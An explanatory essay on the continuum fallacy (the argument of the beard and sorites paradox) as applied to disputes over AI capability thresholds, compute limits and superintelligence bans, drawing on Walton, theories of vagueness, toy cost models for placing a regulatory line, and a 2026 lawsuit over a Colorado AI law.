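# The continuum fallacy in arguments about limits on AI capabilities

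## What the argument of the beard is, and which lines on AI it is used against

The continuum fallacy is the mistake of concluding that two things do not really differ, or that no rule separating them is worth having, because no sharp line lies between them. Its older name, the argument of the beard, comes from the question of how many hairs a man needs on his chin before he has a beard. People can make this mistake wherever they have to draw a line across something gradual, such as age, exam marks, wealth or the abilities of artificial intelligence.

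Applied to AI, the argument starts from how developers release their models. Each new model is somewhat more capable than the one before it, and nobody can point to the single release that turned safe AI into dangerous AI. Two different conclusions might seem to follow:

- The distinction between safe and dangerous AI is empty.
- Nobody can justify a limit on AI, because wherever the limit goes, the systems just below it will be almost the same as the systems just above it.

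These two claims are easy to confuse, but they fail for different reasons. The claim that the distinction is empty is about the systems themselves, and it fails because many small differences can add up to a large one. The claim that nobody can justify a limit is about what people should do, and it fails because a line can be justified even if there is no single right place to put it. For example, a country can have good reason to set a voting age of eighteen even though people don't change overnight on their birthday.

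Showing that safe and dangerous systems really differ does not show that a given limit on AI is a good idea. The limit's drawbacks could outweigh the harm it prevents, for instance. People who object to particular limits often make arguments of this kind, which don't rely on the argument of the beard.

### From the heap to the beard

The puzzle behind the fallacy is traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, a logician of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC. He asked whether one grain of wheat is a heap, then whether two grains are, and so on. The person answering says no at first, but eventually has to admit that there is a heap, and then has to say where it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists this puzzle with others attributed to Eubulides, including the Liar and the Bald Man, which is the same puzzle about the hairs on a head. The paradox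 is now called the sorites, from *soros*, the Greek word for heap.

"Heap" is a vague term, meaning it has clear cases, clear non-cases, and borderline cases in between that nothing settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not help. The encyclopedia calls such a case absolutely borderline, because the question itself is incomplete. In a relative borderline case, the question has an answer but people lack the means to find it. When an evaluator cannot tell whether an AI model is dangerous, the word "dangerous" may be too vague to decide the case, or the evaluator may just need a better test.

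Thouless (1930) turned the old puzzle into a warning about everyday debate in *Straight and Crooked Thinking*, a popular handbook of bad arguments. His chapter on drawing the line begins with a row of paper sheets, arranged from whitest to blackest so that no sheet differs noticeably from its neighbours. He calls this "continuous variation" and thinks it leads people into two opposite errors. They may imagine a sharp division between white and black because the words are sharply different, or deny that white and black differ because the row has no break in it.

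Thouless illustrates the denial with the beard, which he already describes as a very old example. An opponent is asked whether a man with one hair on his chin has a beard, then whether a man with two does, and so on. An opponent who answers "no" at twenty-nine hairs and "yes" at thirty invites ridicule, since a single hair can hardly be the difference between having a beard and not having one. Yet adding hairs one at a time does eventually produce a beard. Thouless also describes a man who loads his camel straw by straw, trusting that one more straw can never hurt, and who then blames the last straw when the camel's back breaks. The camel is arguably closer to the case of AI than the beard is, because an overloaded back breaks regardless of what anyone calls the load.

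Thouless writes that no reasonable person would be fooled by this argument about beards, but that people are fooled by it when their emotions are involved. His political example is someone who attacks the distinction between proletarians and capitalists, beginning by asking when a man becomes a capitalist and whether a working man with £25 in the bank is one. Thouless replies that owning or not owning capital is one of the most important external differences between people, even though the amount they own varies continuously from nothing to a great deal.

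In this reply, Thouless only asserts that the distinction matters, and a reader with other politics would want an argument (he admits in his preface that he has made little attempt at impartiality). In *The Argument of the Beard*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1996) adds the missing condition that denying the difference is a fallacy here if there are genuine grounds for thinking the difference important in social thinking. Identifying an argument of the beard therefore removes one bad objection to a distinction, but doesn't show that the distinction is a good one. Likewise, showing that an opponent has reasoned from the lack of a sharp line in AI doesn't show that any model is dangerous.

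A smooth series may still show that a category is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only our decision to group things that way. One condition philosophers have suggested, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), is that there can be no smooth transition between two natural kinds. Chlorine and argon meet this condition because a chlorine nucleus has seventeen protons, an argon nucleus has eighteen, and no atom can have a number in between. If we accept the condition (some philosophers, including John Dupré, do not), an unbroken series of systems running from safe to dangerous would show that "dangerous AI" is not a natural kind.

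That result is much weaker than it may sound. The same encyclopedia entry gives "culinary vegetables" as an example of a grouping that reflects human interests but isn't arbitrary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives a similar example, "footwear under $100", which is useful to a shopper even though it reflects a budget and no deep fact about shoes. "Dangerous AI" could be a category of this sort, based on people's interest in not being harmed, and the lack of a natural boundary would then be no objection to it.

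### Beard, slope and heap

The argument of the beard has a long history but has had little attention under that name. Walton searched the logic textbooks in the University of Winnipeg's library and his own collection, over two hundred in total by his estimate, and found it treated as a distinct fallacy called "the beard" in nine of them, published between 1930 and 1985. Other books describe the same mistake under other names, so the count measures use of the label rather than how often people make the mistake. T. Edward Damer, who wrote one of the nine, prefers "fallacy of the continuum" and gives the beard as the older name. Two books outside the nine call a very similar mistake the "black-or-white fallacy", a name that most authors reserve for the opposite error.

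The nine textbooks do not agree on what the fallacy is, either. Henry Byerly's defines it as arguing that a distinction is meaningless because it is vague, which is a conclusion about the things being distinguished. W. Ward Fearnside's example is a student shut out of a class with a limit of sixty, who protests that one more will not matter. The student is objecting to a rule, and need not think that full and empty classes are alike. The textbooks therefore use one name for both the "no difference" and the "no justified limit" conclusions, which may be part of why people still confuse them. Some of the examples do not fit any definition. One book quotes a remark supposedly made by Marshal Tito, that America's political system hardly differs from Yugoslavia's because America has two major parties and Yugoslavia one, "a difference of only one party". Walton rightly objects that this argument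 is bad but does not rely on a missing cut-off point.

Walton invents a dispute about abortion to sort out the confusion. Bruce holds that a fetus becomes a person at the start of the third trimester. Wilma replies that the fetus is biologically almost identical one day before that boundary and one day after it, so it is absurd to call it a person on one day and not the other. Walton calls this kind of reply the argument of the beard. It compares two neighbouring cases, one on each side of a proposed line, and takes only one step.

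Wilma then changes her argument and gets Bruce to agree that a fetus which is a person on day thirty of the trimester was also one on day twenty-nine, since one day makes no significant difference. She applies the same reasoning to day twenty-eight, then day twenty-seven, and so on back to the fertilised egg. Walton calls this a sorites slippery slope. It needs a series of cases and a premise that the arguer can reuse for each one, and it ends with a claim about a case far from the one Bruce first accepted.

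In Walton's scheme, the heap paradox is an abstract model of how such a slope works. He borrows an example from the philosopher Max Black: a person four feet tall is short, adding a tenth of an inch leaves a short person short, and therefore everyone is short. Logicians study this argument, which nobody uses to win a dispute, because each step looks valid and each premise looks true, yet the conclusion is plainly false.

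The same difference appears in disputes about AI. Suppose a rule attaches extra duties to any model that scores above a certain mark on a test of hacking ability. A developer is using the argument of the beard if its model scores one point over the mark and it complains that a rival's model, one point under, is practically the same. A critic is using the slope if they first get the regulator to agree that one point never matters, then repeat that step from a plainly dangerous model down to a spam filter.

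Both of these differ from a causal slippery slope, which is a prediction. Someone who warns that licensing the largest AI models this year will lead to licences for all software within a decade is predicting what legislatures will do, and we can assess that by looking at what legislatures have done. Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* points out that the two are sometimes connected, because people may believe a slide is unavoidable when they can see no non-arbitrary place to stop.

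Walton's classification is useful, but not every example fits it neatly. Thouless's beard example counts up hair by hair, which looks more like a series than a comparison of two cases. Walton concedes that the name "argument of the beard" is slightly misleading for this sort of reason, but he keeps it out of respect for the textbooks and says Damer's "continuum" label would also be acceptable. He declines to call any of these arguments fallacious in every use. Asking an opponent to be more precise is usually fair, but it becomes unfair when someone presses so hard that the other side cannot properly respond. He leaves open how to tell when that has happened in a given case.

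Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, uses "Continuum Fallacy" for a different mistake, which is to assume that an endlessly decreasing sequence must eventually reach any given lower level. The sequence 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on (1 + 1/*n*), for example, decreases forever but never reaches 1. Broome finds the mistake in Larry Temkin's argument about a series of ever milder pains, which is supposed to lead from torture to the discomfort of a hangnail, and in Derek Parfit's argument that repeatedly trading a little wellbeing for a larger population must end with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The levels of wellbeing in Parfit's series could instead converge on some limit well above "barely worth living". Broome's diagnosis would hold even if every comparison were perfectly precise, so it does not depend on vagueness. Counting hairs cannot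 involve this error, because removing one hair at a time will reach any lower count in a finite number of steps. Disputes about limits on AI involve the fallacy that Damer described, not Broome's.

### The lines on AI

Those disputes concern three main kinds of line. The first is the compute threshold, a stated amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Lawmakers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetical steps computers carry out to train the model. The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold. Computation is an easily measured proxy for lawmakers' actual concern, which is what a model trained with that much of it might be able to do.

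AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. A company might define one by whether a model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This is closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is, but it relies on vague words like "serious".

Finally, some researchers and campaigners have proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence, roughly, AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The other two kinds of line, by contrast, mostly attach duties or safeguards to systems that developers continue to build.

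The argument of the beard takes a different form against each of these. Walton distinguishes a vague criterion, which has no exact cut-off, from an arbitrary one, and people can call a criterion arbitrary even when its cut-off is exact. A compute threshold isn't vague, since a model trained with one operation too few is under it, but a critic can call the number arbitrary. The natural complaint against a capability threshold is that it is vague, and if a company answers by naming an exact test score, critics will then call the score arbitrary. With superintelligence, the critic attacks the term itself, and the argument is harder to dismiss than it is for beards. Its conclusion about beards is plainly absurd because everyone has seen one, but there is no existing system that both sides accept as a clear case of superintelligence.

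## Why "no sharp boundary" does not imply "no difference"

Neighbouring models in a series may well be almost the same, but anyone who claims that safe and dangerous AI do not really differ has to extend that similarity to models far apart in the series. Writing the argument out as premises makes the flaw in that step easier to see.

The philosopher Trudy Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, calls the slippery slope that exploits vagueness the "fallacy of assimilation", and Walton reproduces her premises. With AI models as the cases, they run roughly as follows:

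1. Model A is safe.
2. Models B, C, D and so on form a series, in which each model differs from the one before it only by an amount x.
3. Considered in itself, a difference of x is insignificant.
4. Therefore the models do not differ in safety, and all of them are equally safe.

Premise 3 is about a single step, while the conclusion is about all the steps together. To connect them, the arguer needs a further premise that any number of insignificant differences add up to an insignificant difference. That premise is false, since a dripping tap can eventually fill a bath, but the argument can persuade people because it leaves the premise unstated. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow even for neighbouring models, since two models that differ insignificantly are only nearly equally safe.

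Monroe Beardsley, in a textbook that Walton also quotes, gives a much shorter version of the mistake, which argues that a large difference of degree isn't large because it consists of many small ones. The conclusion contradicts the premise, though people rarely state the argument so explicitly. Damer thinks the same assumption lies behind the common remark that something is "only a matter of degree", where "only" suggests that differences of degree must be small.

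### A thousand small steps

Suppose a developer releases versions of a model numbered from 0 to 1,000. Let p(n) be the chance that an unskilled user completes some dangerous task with the help of version n, and suppose that

p(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(n − 500)/50))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This fictional series follows an S-shaped curve. The user's chance of success stays close to zero for the early versions, climbs through the middle ones and levels off near certainty. It is about 0.7% at version 250, 12% at version 400, 50% at version 500 and 88% at version 600.

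The curve has no jumps. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p)/50, which is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points per version. The largest steps between consecutive versions are therefore the two on either side of version 500, and each adds slightly less than 0.5 points. Yet the user's chance is about 0.005% with version 0 and about 99.995% with version 1,000. These two versions differ only in degree, but the difference is nearly as large as a difference between two probabilities can be.

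Testers would struggle to detect any one of these steps. To tell a 50% success rate from a 50.5% one at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, they would need about 157,000 users on each version. Ten users on each would be enough to tell version 0 from version 1,000. A developer that compared each release only with the one before it could therefore honestly report "no detectable change" a thousand times in a row. It would notice the change if it compared new releases with a fixed baseline.

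If no single step in any series changes a quantity by more than e, then N steps cannot change it by more than N × e. Small steps therefore guarantee a small total change only when N × e is small. Here N × e is 1,000 × 0.5, or 500 percentage points, which rules out nothing, because a probability can change by at most 100 points. Showing that version 1,000 is within one point of version 0 would require showing that the average step is no bigger than 0.001 points.

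The bound doesn't show that small steps must add up to a large difference, either. The steps could be far smaller than in this example, or some versions could lose ability that others had gained. Testing can show whether a real series of AI models looks like this one, and a critic whose test results show that the total change is small has a much better argument than the continuum fallacy.

### The tolerance premise

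The two ends of the series differ by almost 100 percentage points, regardless of which versions people call safe. A critic might accept this and still say that the word "safe" can't mark the difference, because no version is the last safe one. This objection about the word is the sorites paradox proper.

Let S(n) mean "version n is safe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general form of the inductive sorites, which here becomes:

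1. S(0)
2. ∀n (S(n) → S(n + 1))
3. Therefore ∀n S(n)

The argument has two premises: version 0 is safe, and for every n, if version n is safe, then version n + 1 is safe too. The conclusion that every version is safe follows by ordinary mathematical induction. Version 0 gives an unskilled user one chance in about 22,000, so the first premise looks fine for this example. That leaves the second, the tolerance premise, which is the claim that one small step along a series never changes whether the term applies.

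The encyclopedia's line-drawing sorites starts from the same place and goes the other way:

1. S(0)
2. ¬∀n S(n)
3. Therefore ∃n (S(n) ∧ ¬S(n + 1))

If version 0 is safe and some later version is not, then one of the unsafe versions must be the earliest. It can't be version 0, so it has a predecessor, and that predecessor is safe. Some safe version is therefore followed immediately by an unsafe one, which is what the tolerance premise denies. So people who use the word "safe" seem to have to draw a line in the series, and also seem not to be allowed to.

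We have good reason to reject the tolerance premise even before we consider how to solve the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports that the logician George Boolos pointed out that a premise of this kind implies absurd conditionals as well as plausible ones. People who agree to the premise are thinking of conditionals like "if version 0 is safe, then version 1 is safe", but it also implies "if version 0 is safe, then version 1,000 is safe", which hardly anyone would accept after seeing the two success rates.

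The tolerance premise also doesn't help people who want fewer limits on AI, because it supports the opposite conclusion equally well. They can use it to argue up from version 0 that nothing is dangerous, but an opponent can start from version 1,000, which is plainly dangerous, and remove one step at a time to conclude that version 0 is dangerous too.

"A tiny change doesn't make a safe model dangerous" still sounds true. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, argues that this is because people mistake a loose generalisation for a strict one. "Dogs bark" is true even though some dogs don't, and the claim about tiny changes could be true in the same way, as a good guide to what normally happens. But the sorites argument works only if the claim has no exceptions, since a single exception breaks the chain. Watson adds that people form these intuitions by imagining "just a little" more of something, so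 the intuitions are weak evidence about an exact unit such as one hair or one cent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diana Raffman's explanation is based on how people compare cases. People reasonably give two neighbouring cases the same verdict when they look at them side by side, but they can change the verdict between one pair and the next. They might call version 400 safe when comparing it with version 399, and dangerous when comparing it with version 401. No conclusion about version 1,000 follows, even if they give both versions in every neighbouring pair the same verdict.

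### Where the boundary goes

In classical logic, if the tolerance premise is false and it is not true that one step never makes a difference, then some step does, and there is a last safe version. Most philosophers of vagueness still reject the premise, but they disagree about how to handle this unwelcome consequence.

To compare their answers, suppose people agree that a version is safe if it gives the user less than a 1% chance of success and dangerous if it gives at least 50%, and that nothing settles the cases in between. Versions 0 to 270 are then clearly safe, versions 271 to 499 are borderline, and versions 500 to 1,000 are clearly dangerous. In practice, the edges of the borderline region would also be blurred. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for any theory that sorts cases into three sharply bounded groups.

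Epistemicists hold that there is a last safe version and that nobody can find out which it is. On their view, the tolerance premise is false at one of the 230 steps between version 270 and version 500. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, thinks that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who called a version near the boundary safe might be right, but only by luck, so they wouldn't know that it was safe.

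Even epistemicists admit that their claim of a sharp but unknown boundary is hard to believe, but it helps explain why the paradox is persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with bets. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to lie at any of the 230 steps. Someone who bets at each step that the boundary isn't there has a 99.6% chance of winning each bet, but is certain to lose one of them. The contradiction comes from treating the small probability that the boundary lies at each step as zero.

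Watson, an epistemicist, tries to avoid a single boundary. He suggests that true and false answers are scattered irregularly through the borderline region. That seems awkward for "safe", because a version could then be safe while a less capable one was not.

Supervaluationists think that speakers have never settled exactly what "safe" means, and that several precise meanings are equally acceptable. A cut-off at a 1% chance of success makes version 270 the last safe one, a 10% cut-off makes it version 390, and a 50% cut-off makes it version 499. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Some version is the last safe one" is therefore true, since every cut-off has one, but "version 390 is the last safe one" is neither true nor false, since it is true on only some cut-offs. The tolerance premise is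 false because it fails at some step on every cut-off, but there is no single step at which it fails on all of them.

The approach allows "some version is the last safe one" to be true even though it isn't true of any particular version, which critics find strange. But it fits how people treat other things with unclear edges. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no exact millimetre where Mount Everest stops on the way down to the valley, but the summit is still on Everest.

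Degree theorists give up the idea that every statement is simply true or false. "Version n is safe" can be wholly true, with a value of 1, wholly false, with a value of 0, or somewhere in between. Suppose its value is 1 up to version 270 and then falls in equal steps to 0 at version 500, losing 1/230, or about 0.0043, each time. The logic in *True, Truer, Truest*, which goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, has this rule for conditionals:

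V(A → B) = min(1, 1 − V(A) + V(B))

Here V(A) is the degree to which A is true, and min is the smaller of the two numbers. The conditional "if A, then B" is wholly true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between V(A) and V(B).

In the conditional "if version 400 is safe, then version 401 is safe", the first part has a value of 100/230, or about 0.435, and the second a value of 99/230, or about 0.430, so the whole conditional has a value of about 0.996. The same is true of all 230 conditionals in this part of the series, and the other 770 are wholly true. Every premise is therefore at least 99.5% true, which would explain why people accept them one after another. But the small losses add up. The value of "version n is safe" falls to about 0.57 by version 370, after a hundred of these steps, and to 0 by version 500, where it stays for the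 remaining 500 steps. This is the same calculation as before, with degrees of truth in place of probabilities.

The theory's neat figures are both an attraction and a weakness. It is hard to say why truth should fall in equal steps, or why it should start falling at version 271 rather than 268, and the theorist who wanted to avoid one sharp line now has many. Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist can reply that the numbers are only a model, just as a many-sided polygon can be a good model of a circle.

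These disagreements are about the borderline cases. The theories give the same verdict on both ends of the series:

| | Version 0 | Version 400 | Version 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's chance of success | 0.005% | 12% | 99.995% |
| "It is safe", to an epistemicist | True | True or false, but nobody can know which | False |
| "It is safe", to a supervaluationist | True | Neither true nor false | False |
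| "It is safe", to a degree theorist | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |

All three theories therefore give some support to the claim that nobody can prove version 400 dangerous, but none supports the claim that version 1,000 is no more dangerous than version 0. Whether a rule could still reasonably cover version 400 is a separate question.

### Nihilism

A few philosophers accept the paradoxical conclusion instead. They can't accept every sorites argument, because one would make every model version safe and its reverse would make every version dangerous. In 1979, Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted only the arguments that conclude a vague term applies to nothing. On their view, no number of grains makes a heap, and nobody is bald, rich or poor. In *What Won't Escape Sorites Arguments*, Grim lists swizzle sticks, stones, tables and people, including Unger himself, among the things whose existence they argued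 against. On this view, no model version would be safe or dangerous.

This view is more defensible than it sounds, because nihilists can keep classical logic without believing in a boundary that nobody can find. They can also point to how casually words get their meanings. Unger, in *Why There Are No People*, asks readers to imagine an oddly shaped object, call it a "nacknick", and use the same word for anything else they think is suitably similar in shape. The instruction is easy to follow, but it doesn't specify how similar the shapes must be, so anyone can construct a sorites argument about nacknicks. If ordinary words got their meanings in much the same way, exact boundaries would be surprising.

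Other philosophers think the argument draws its conclusion too quickly. *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979) replies to Unger's claim that only a kind of miracle could save ordinary things from the sorites. It argues that no miracle is needed if some statements are neither true nor false, which is how supervaluationists treat borderline cases. It also criticises Wheeler for assuming that ordinary things must form real kinds if they exist at all. A critic makes a similar assumption when they say that "dangerous AI" must be a natural kind or else mean nothing.

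Braun and Sider (2007) defend a milder nihilism in *Vague, So Untrue*. They argue that a sentence needs a single exact meaning to be true or false, and that vague sentences don't have one. "Snow is white" is therefore not true, and neither is "George W. Bush was President of the United States in 2002". But they don't want anyone to stop saying such things, and they think speakers normally ignore vagueness without harm. They call a sentence "approximately true" if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise. "Version 1,000 is dangerous" would be approximately true and "version 400 is dangerous" would not, so their view preserves the distinction that the continuum fallacy was supposed to abolish.

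The more radical kind of nihilism does abolish the difference, but it doesn't help someone who objects only to limits on AI. Such a person usually wants to say that existing models are safe, that regulation would be a burden on developers, or that it would hold back innovation. "Safe", "burden" and "innovation" are all vague words. One minute of paperwork a year isn't a burden on a company, and adding one more minute never makes it a burden, so by the same reasoning no amount of paperwork is a burden. Likewise, a program identical to last year's isn't an innovation, and changing one more character never makes it one, so no program is an innovation. A consistent nihilist would have to give up these objections to the limit along with the word "dangerous".

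The critic could follow Braun and Sider and say that "ten thousand hours of paperwork is a burden" is at least approximately true. But then "version 1,000 is dangerous" is approximately true for the same reason. Or the critic could replace the vague words with exact ones, so that "safe" means giving an unskilled user less than a 10% chance of success. That would draw a sharp line between version 390, which is safe, and version 391, which is not.

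## Why "no sharp boundary" does not imply "no point in a rule"

A critic who defines "safe" as less than a 10% chance of success may have no good reason for choosing 10% over 9% or 11%. Someone could therefore accept that version 0 and version 1,000 are very different, but still object that every line between them is arbitrary and that no government would be justified in enforcing one. Test results alone can't refute this objection.

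### Too vague, then too arbitrary

Rules about AI usually work by classifying models. A regulator might reason that a model scored 80 on a test of hacking ability, that any model scoring 80 or more is high-risk, and that this model is therefore high-risk. Walton sets out two standard ways to attack such a classification. If F is the property that the classification depends on, the argument from vagueness runs roughly as follows:

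1. F is too vague to give the precision that this classification needs.
2. Therefore, we should reject the classification.

The argument from arbitrariness is similar:

1. F is an arbitrary basis for this classification.
2. Therefore, we should reject the classification.

Either argument can put the burden of replying on the other side, but Walton tests the argument from arbitrariness with two critical questions. Is F really arbitrary, and is arbitrariness enough reason to reject it? Showing that a limit on AI is arbitrary answers only the first question.

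The fact that a line is arbitrary is often not a sufficient reason to reject it. Fearnside, who gave the example of the student shut out of a full class, wrote that lines such as the legal ages for driving and voting are arbitrary in the sense that they are matters of human convenience, which doesn't make them unfair. If a line turns out to be in a bad place, people can move it.

The argument from vagueness needs a similar test, and Walton builds it into the premise by requiring that F be too vague for its purpose, not just vague. "Drive slowly near the school" is clear enough as advice to a friend, but may be too vague for a law that takes away people's driving licences.

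The two arguments can be used in turn, first against a vague rule and then against the precise rule that replaces it. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that gives "serious help" to someone making a poison. A developer complains that nobody can tell what "serious" means, so the legislature replaces the phrase with a mark of 60 out of 100 on a particular test. The developer's model scores 60, and the developer now calls the mark arbitrary. One of the textbooks in Walton's survey describes the same dispute in a classroom, where a student with 59 marks says that a single point shouldn't decide whether he passes. If the instructor agrees and lowers the pass mark, the next student can make the same complaint about the new one. An instructor who gives up on pass marks altogether will have to treat a student with zero and a student with 100 alike.

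Every rule either has an exact cut-off or lacks one, so anyone who rejects a rule merely for being vague or arbitrary has to reject every rule. That includes rules the developer probably relies on, such as a contract that promises delivery "within a reasonable time" or a patent that expires after exactly twenty years.

Someone may make both complaints in good faith, though. They might think that "serious help" is too vague for a law with prison sentences, and also that the replacement test measures the wrong skills. A better draft could address both complaints. We can often tell whether critics are arguing in good faith by asking what rule they would accept.

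Walton allows two honest replies to the trap. A legislature can keep a vague criterion and admit that it is vague, or adopt an exact one and defend it while admitting that it is arbitrary. The second reply makes sense if there are good reasons to have some line but no strong reason to prefer this line to nearby ones.

### What a line costs

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that models lie evenly along a capability scale from 0 to 10, and that the chance that a model at point x is dangerous is

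p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 6)))

This is another S-shaped curve with no jumps. The chance is about 2% at point 2, 27% at point 5, 50% at point 6 and 98% at point 10. Restricting a model costs 1, whether or not it is dangerous, because people lose some of its benefits and the developer has to comply with the rules. Leaving a dangerous model unrestricted costs 4. Suppose also that a restriction prevents all of this harm. If a regulator restricts every model above a line at t, the total cost for every ten models is

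C(t) = (10 − t) + 4 ∫₀ᵗ p(x) dx

Drawing the line at any given point has two downsides, the burden of restricting the models above it and the expected harm from the models below it.

| Where the line is | Cost of restrictions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every model restricted) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4.9 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
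| 8 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| No line | 0.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The best place for the line is where the loss from restricting a model equals the expected harm from leaving it unrestricted. At point x, that expected harm is 4 × p(x), which equals the loss of 1 from restriction when p(x) is one quarter, at x = 6 − ln 3, or about 4.9. In general, a restriction that prevents all the harm is worth imposing when the chance of danger is greater than the loss from the restriction divided by the harm a dangerous model would do.

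The total cost hardly changes around this point. Any line between 4 and 5.7 gives a total less than 5% above the minimum, and rounding 4.9 up to 5 adds less than 0.01. The regulator can therefore admit that the choice between 4.9 and 5 barely matters and still justify having a line, because having none would add about 9.8 to the total.

A developer whose model is just above the line can still complain that a model just below it is almost the same. This is true, but it would be true even of the best possible line. The choice between restricting a model and leaving it alone matters least for models right next to the best line, so mistakes about them do the least harm. The complaint also has no bearing on how to treat models at point 9.

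The developer might more reasonably complain that its model is probably harmless, since three in four models at the best line are. This line restricts about 5.1 of every ten models, including about 1.4 that would never have hurt anyone. The calculation includes the loss to the developers of those harmless models, but the harm prevented by restricting the others outweighs it.

A line can also be so badly placed that it is worse than restricting everything, as a line at 8 is in this example. Any line is still better than none here, since even restricting everything is better than doing nothing, but that depends on the numbers.

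### When no line is better

Suppose a dangerous model causes a loss of only 1. A restriction then causes as much loss as a model that is certain to be dangerous, and no model on the scale is certain to be. The total loss is 4.0 with no line and 5.4 with a line at 4.9. Opponents of the limit would be right, even though the most capable models are still far more likely to be dangerous than the least capable ones.

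Opponents would also be right if the chance of danger were 20% everywhere on the scale. The expected loss would then be 0.8 from leaving a model alone and 1 from restricting it, so it would be best to restrict nothing. If the chance were 30% everywhere, the expected loss from leaving a model alone would be 1.2, and it would be best to restrict everything. A line partway up the scale is never the best choice here, because a model's position on the scale is unrelated to how dangerous it is. Critics who call a test score or an amount of computation a bad proxy for danger make a milder version of this objection.

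Restrictions might also fail to prevent the harm. If they prevented only a quarter of it, restricting even a certainly dangerous model would save no more than it cost. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, and warns that AI companies could respond to strict rules by moving to countries with looser ones. It suggests applying the rules to the models that people in a country can use, since customers are unlikely to move abroad for a different model. It also lists slower innovation, more power for the few companies that get a licence, and governments abusing their control over the technology as possible side effects. Someone who expects these effects to be severe should put the cost of a restriction well above 1.

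None of these objections depends on vagueness. Suppose that every model below point 6 were harmless and every model above it were dangerous, but that each dangerous model did only 0.5 of harm. Drawing a line at that sharp boundary would still be a mistake, because we would lose 4 to prevent 2 of harm. A sharp boundary in the facts is therefore neither necessary for a worthwhile rule nor enough to justify one.

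In a real dispute, nobody knows the figures, and people's guesses about the harm may differ enormously. Someone who puts the harm from a dangerous model at 100 rather than 4 should want to restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, which moves the best line from 4.9 down to 1.4. Two people could agree about what every model can do and still disagree this much about the rule. They would make more progress by discussing the size of the harm than whether the boundary of "dangerous" is sharp.

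### Fair notice and official discretion

Adding up costs leaves out an important objection to vague rules. Under the ideal of the rule of law, people's lives should be governed by law rather than by the wishes of officials. People should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them, and officials shouldn't be free to enforce it against whomever they like. A vague limit on AI could keep total costs low and still be unfair to a developer who couldn't have known whether a model exceeded it.

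Elon Musk's company xAI made this objection in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The company complained that the law failed to define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" adequately (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*). Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and xAI argued that the law's "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement". Later that month, a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement (HR Dive, 2026). Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one about automated decisions with serious consequences (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

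xAI's complaint isn't the continuum fallacy. The company didn't need to claim that high-risk systems are no different from other systems, only that the law's words were too unclear for the power they gave to one official. That is Walton's argument from vagueness in its reasonable form, and assessing it means looking at how often developers would be unsure of their duties and what could happen to them if they guessed wrong.

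The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott accepts much of this objection as it applies to vague laws but rejects its conclusion. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), he imagines a million defendants charged over raves under a law that depends on the phrase "serious distress". The first is clearly guilty and the last is clearly not, but each defendant's case is practically the same as the next one's. A court has to convict or acquit each defendant, so at some point it must convict one and acquit the next. Endicott admits that the court could do no better there than flip a coin. Its decision would be arbitrary in three ordinary senses: the law wouldn't constrain the judge, similar people would be treated differently, and some defendants couldn't have predicted the result.

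But he denies that a vague law is always a failure of the rule of law. One reason is that no legal system could manage without vague laws. He thinks nobody could replace words like "torture" or "riot" with a precise list that the police could use. Another is that precision can make a law arbitrary in a fourth sense, which he considers the important one, by making its requirements depart from the reasons for having it. If a legislature defined a rave by a certain number of decibels at a certain distance for a certain number of minutes, the definition would cover some harmless concerts, miss some harmful ones, or both. A fixed time limit for bringing a criminal case to trial might be too long for shoplifting and too short for a complicated fraud.

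Exact rules don't always remove uncertainty either. Endicott quotes an Ontario regulation that prohibited people from taking bullfrogs unless the tibia, a leg bone, was at least five centimetres long. He asks what happens if one tibia is longer than five centimetres and the other is shorter, or if the bone is curved and its length depends on whether one uses a ruler or a tape. A test-score threshold for AI models would have similar problems. A model might score 58 on one run and 62 on another, or reach the threshold only when someone gives it extra software tools.

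Endicott's argument works well against the assumption that a numerical limit is always fairer than a vague word. It does less for a defendant whose borderline case the court decides arbitrarily. Even if the law as a whole is in good order, this person is punished while someone who did almost the same thing is not. How bad that is depends on the consequences the law attaches to borderline cases. Requiring a developer to run another month of tests on a borderline model is much less troubling than sending its directors to prison. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by punishing only clear violations, or by letting developers ask for a binding ruling before they release a model.

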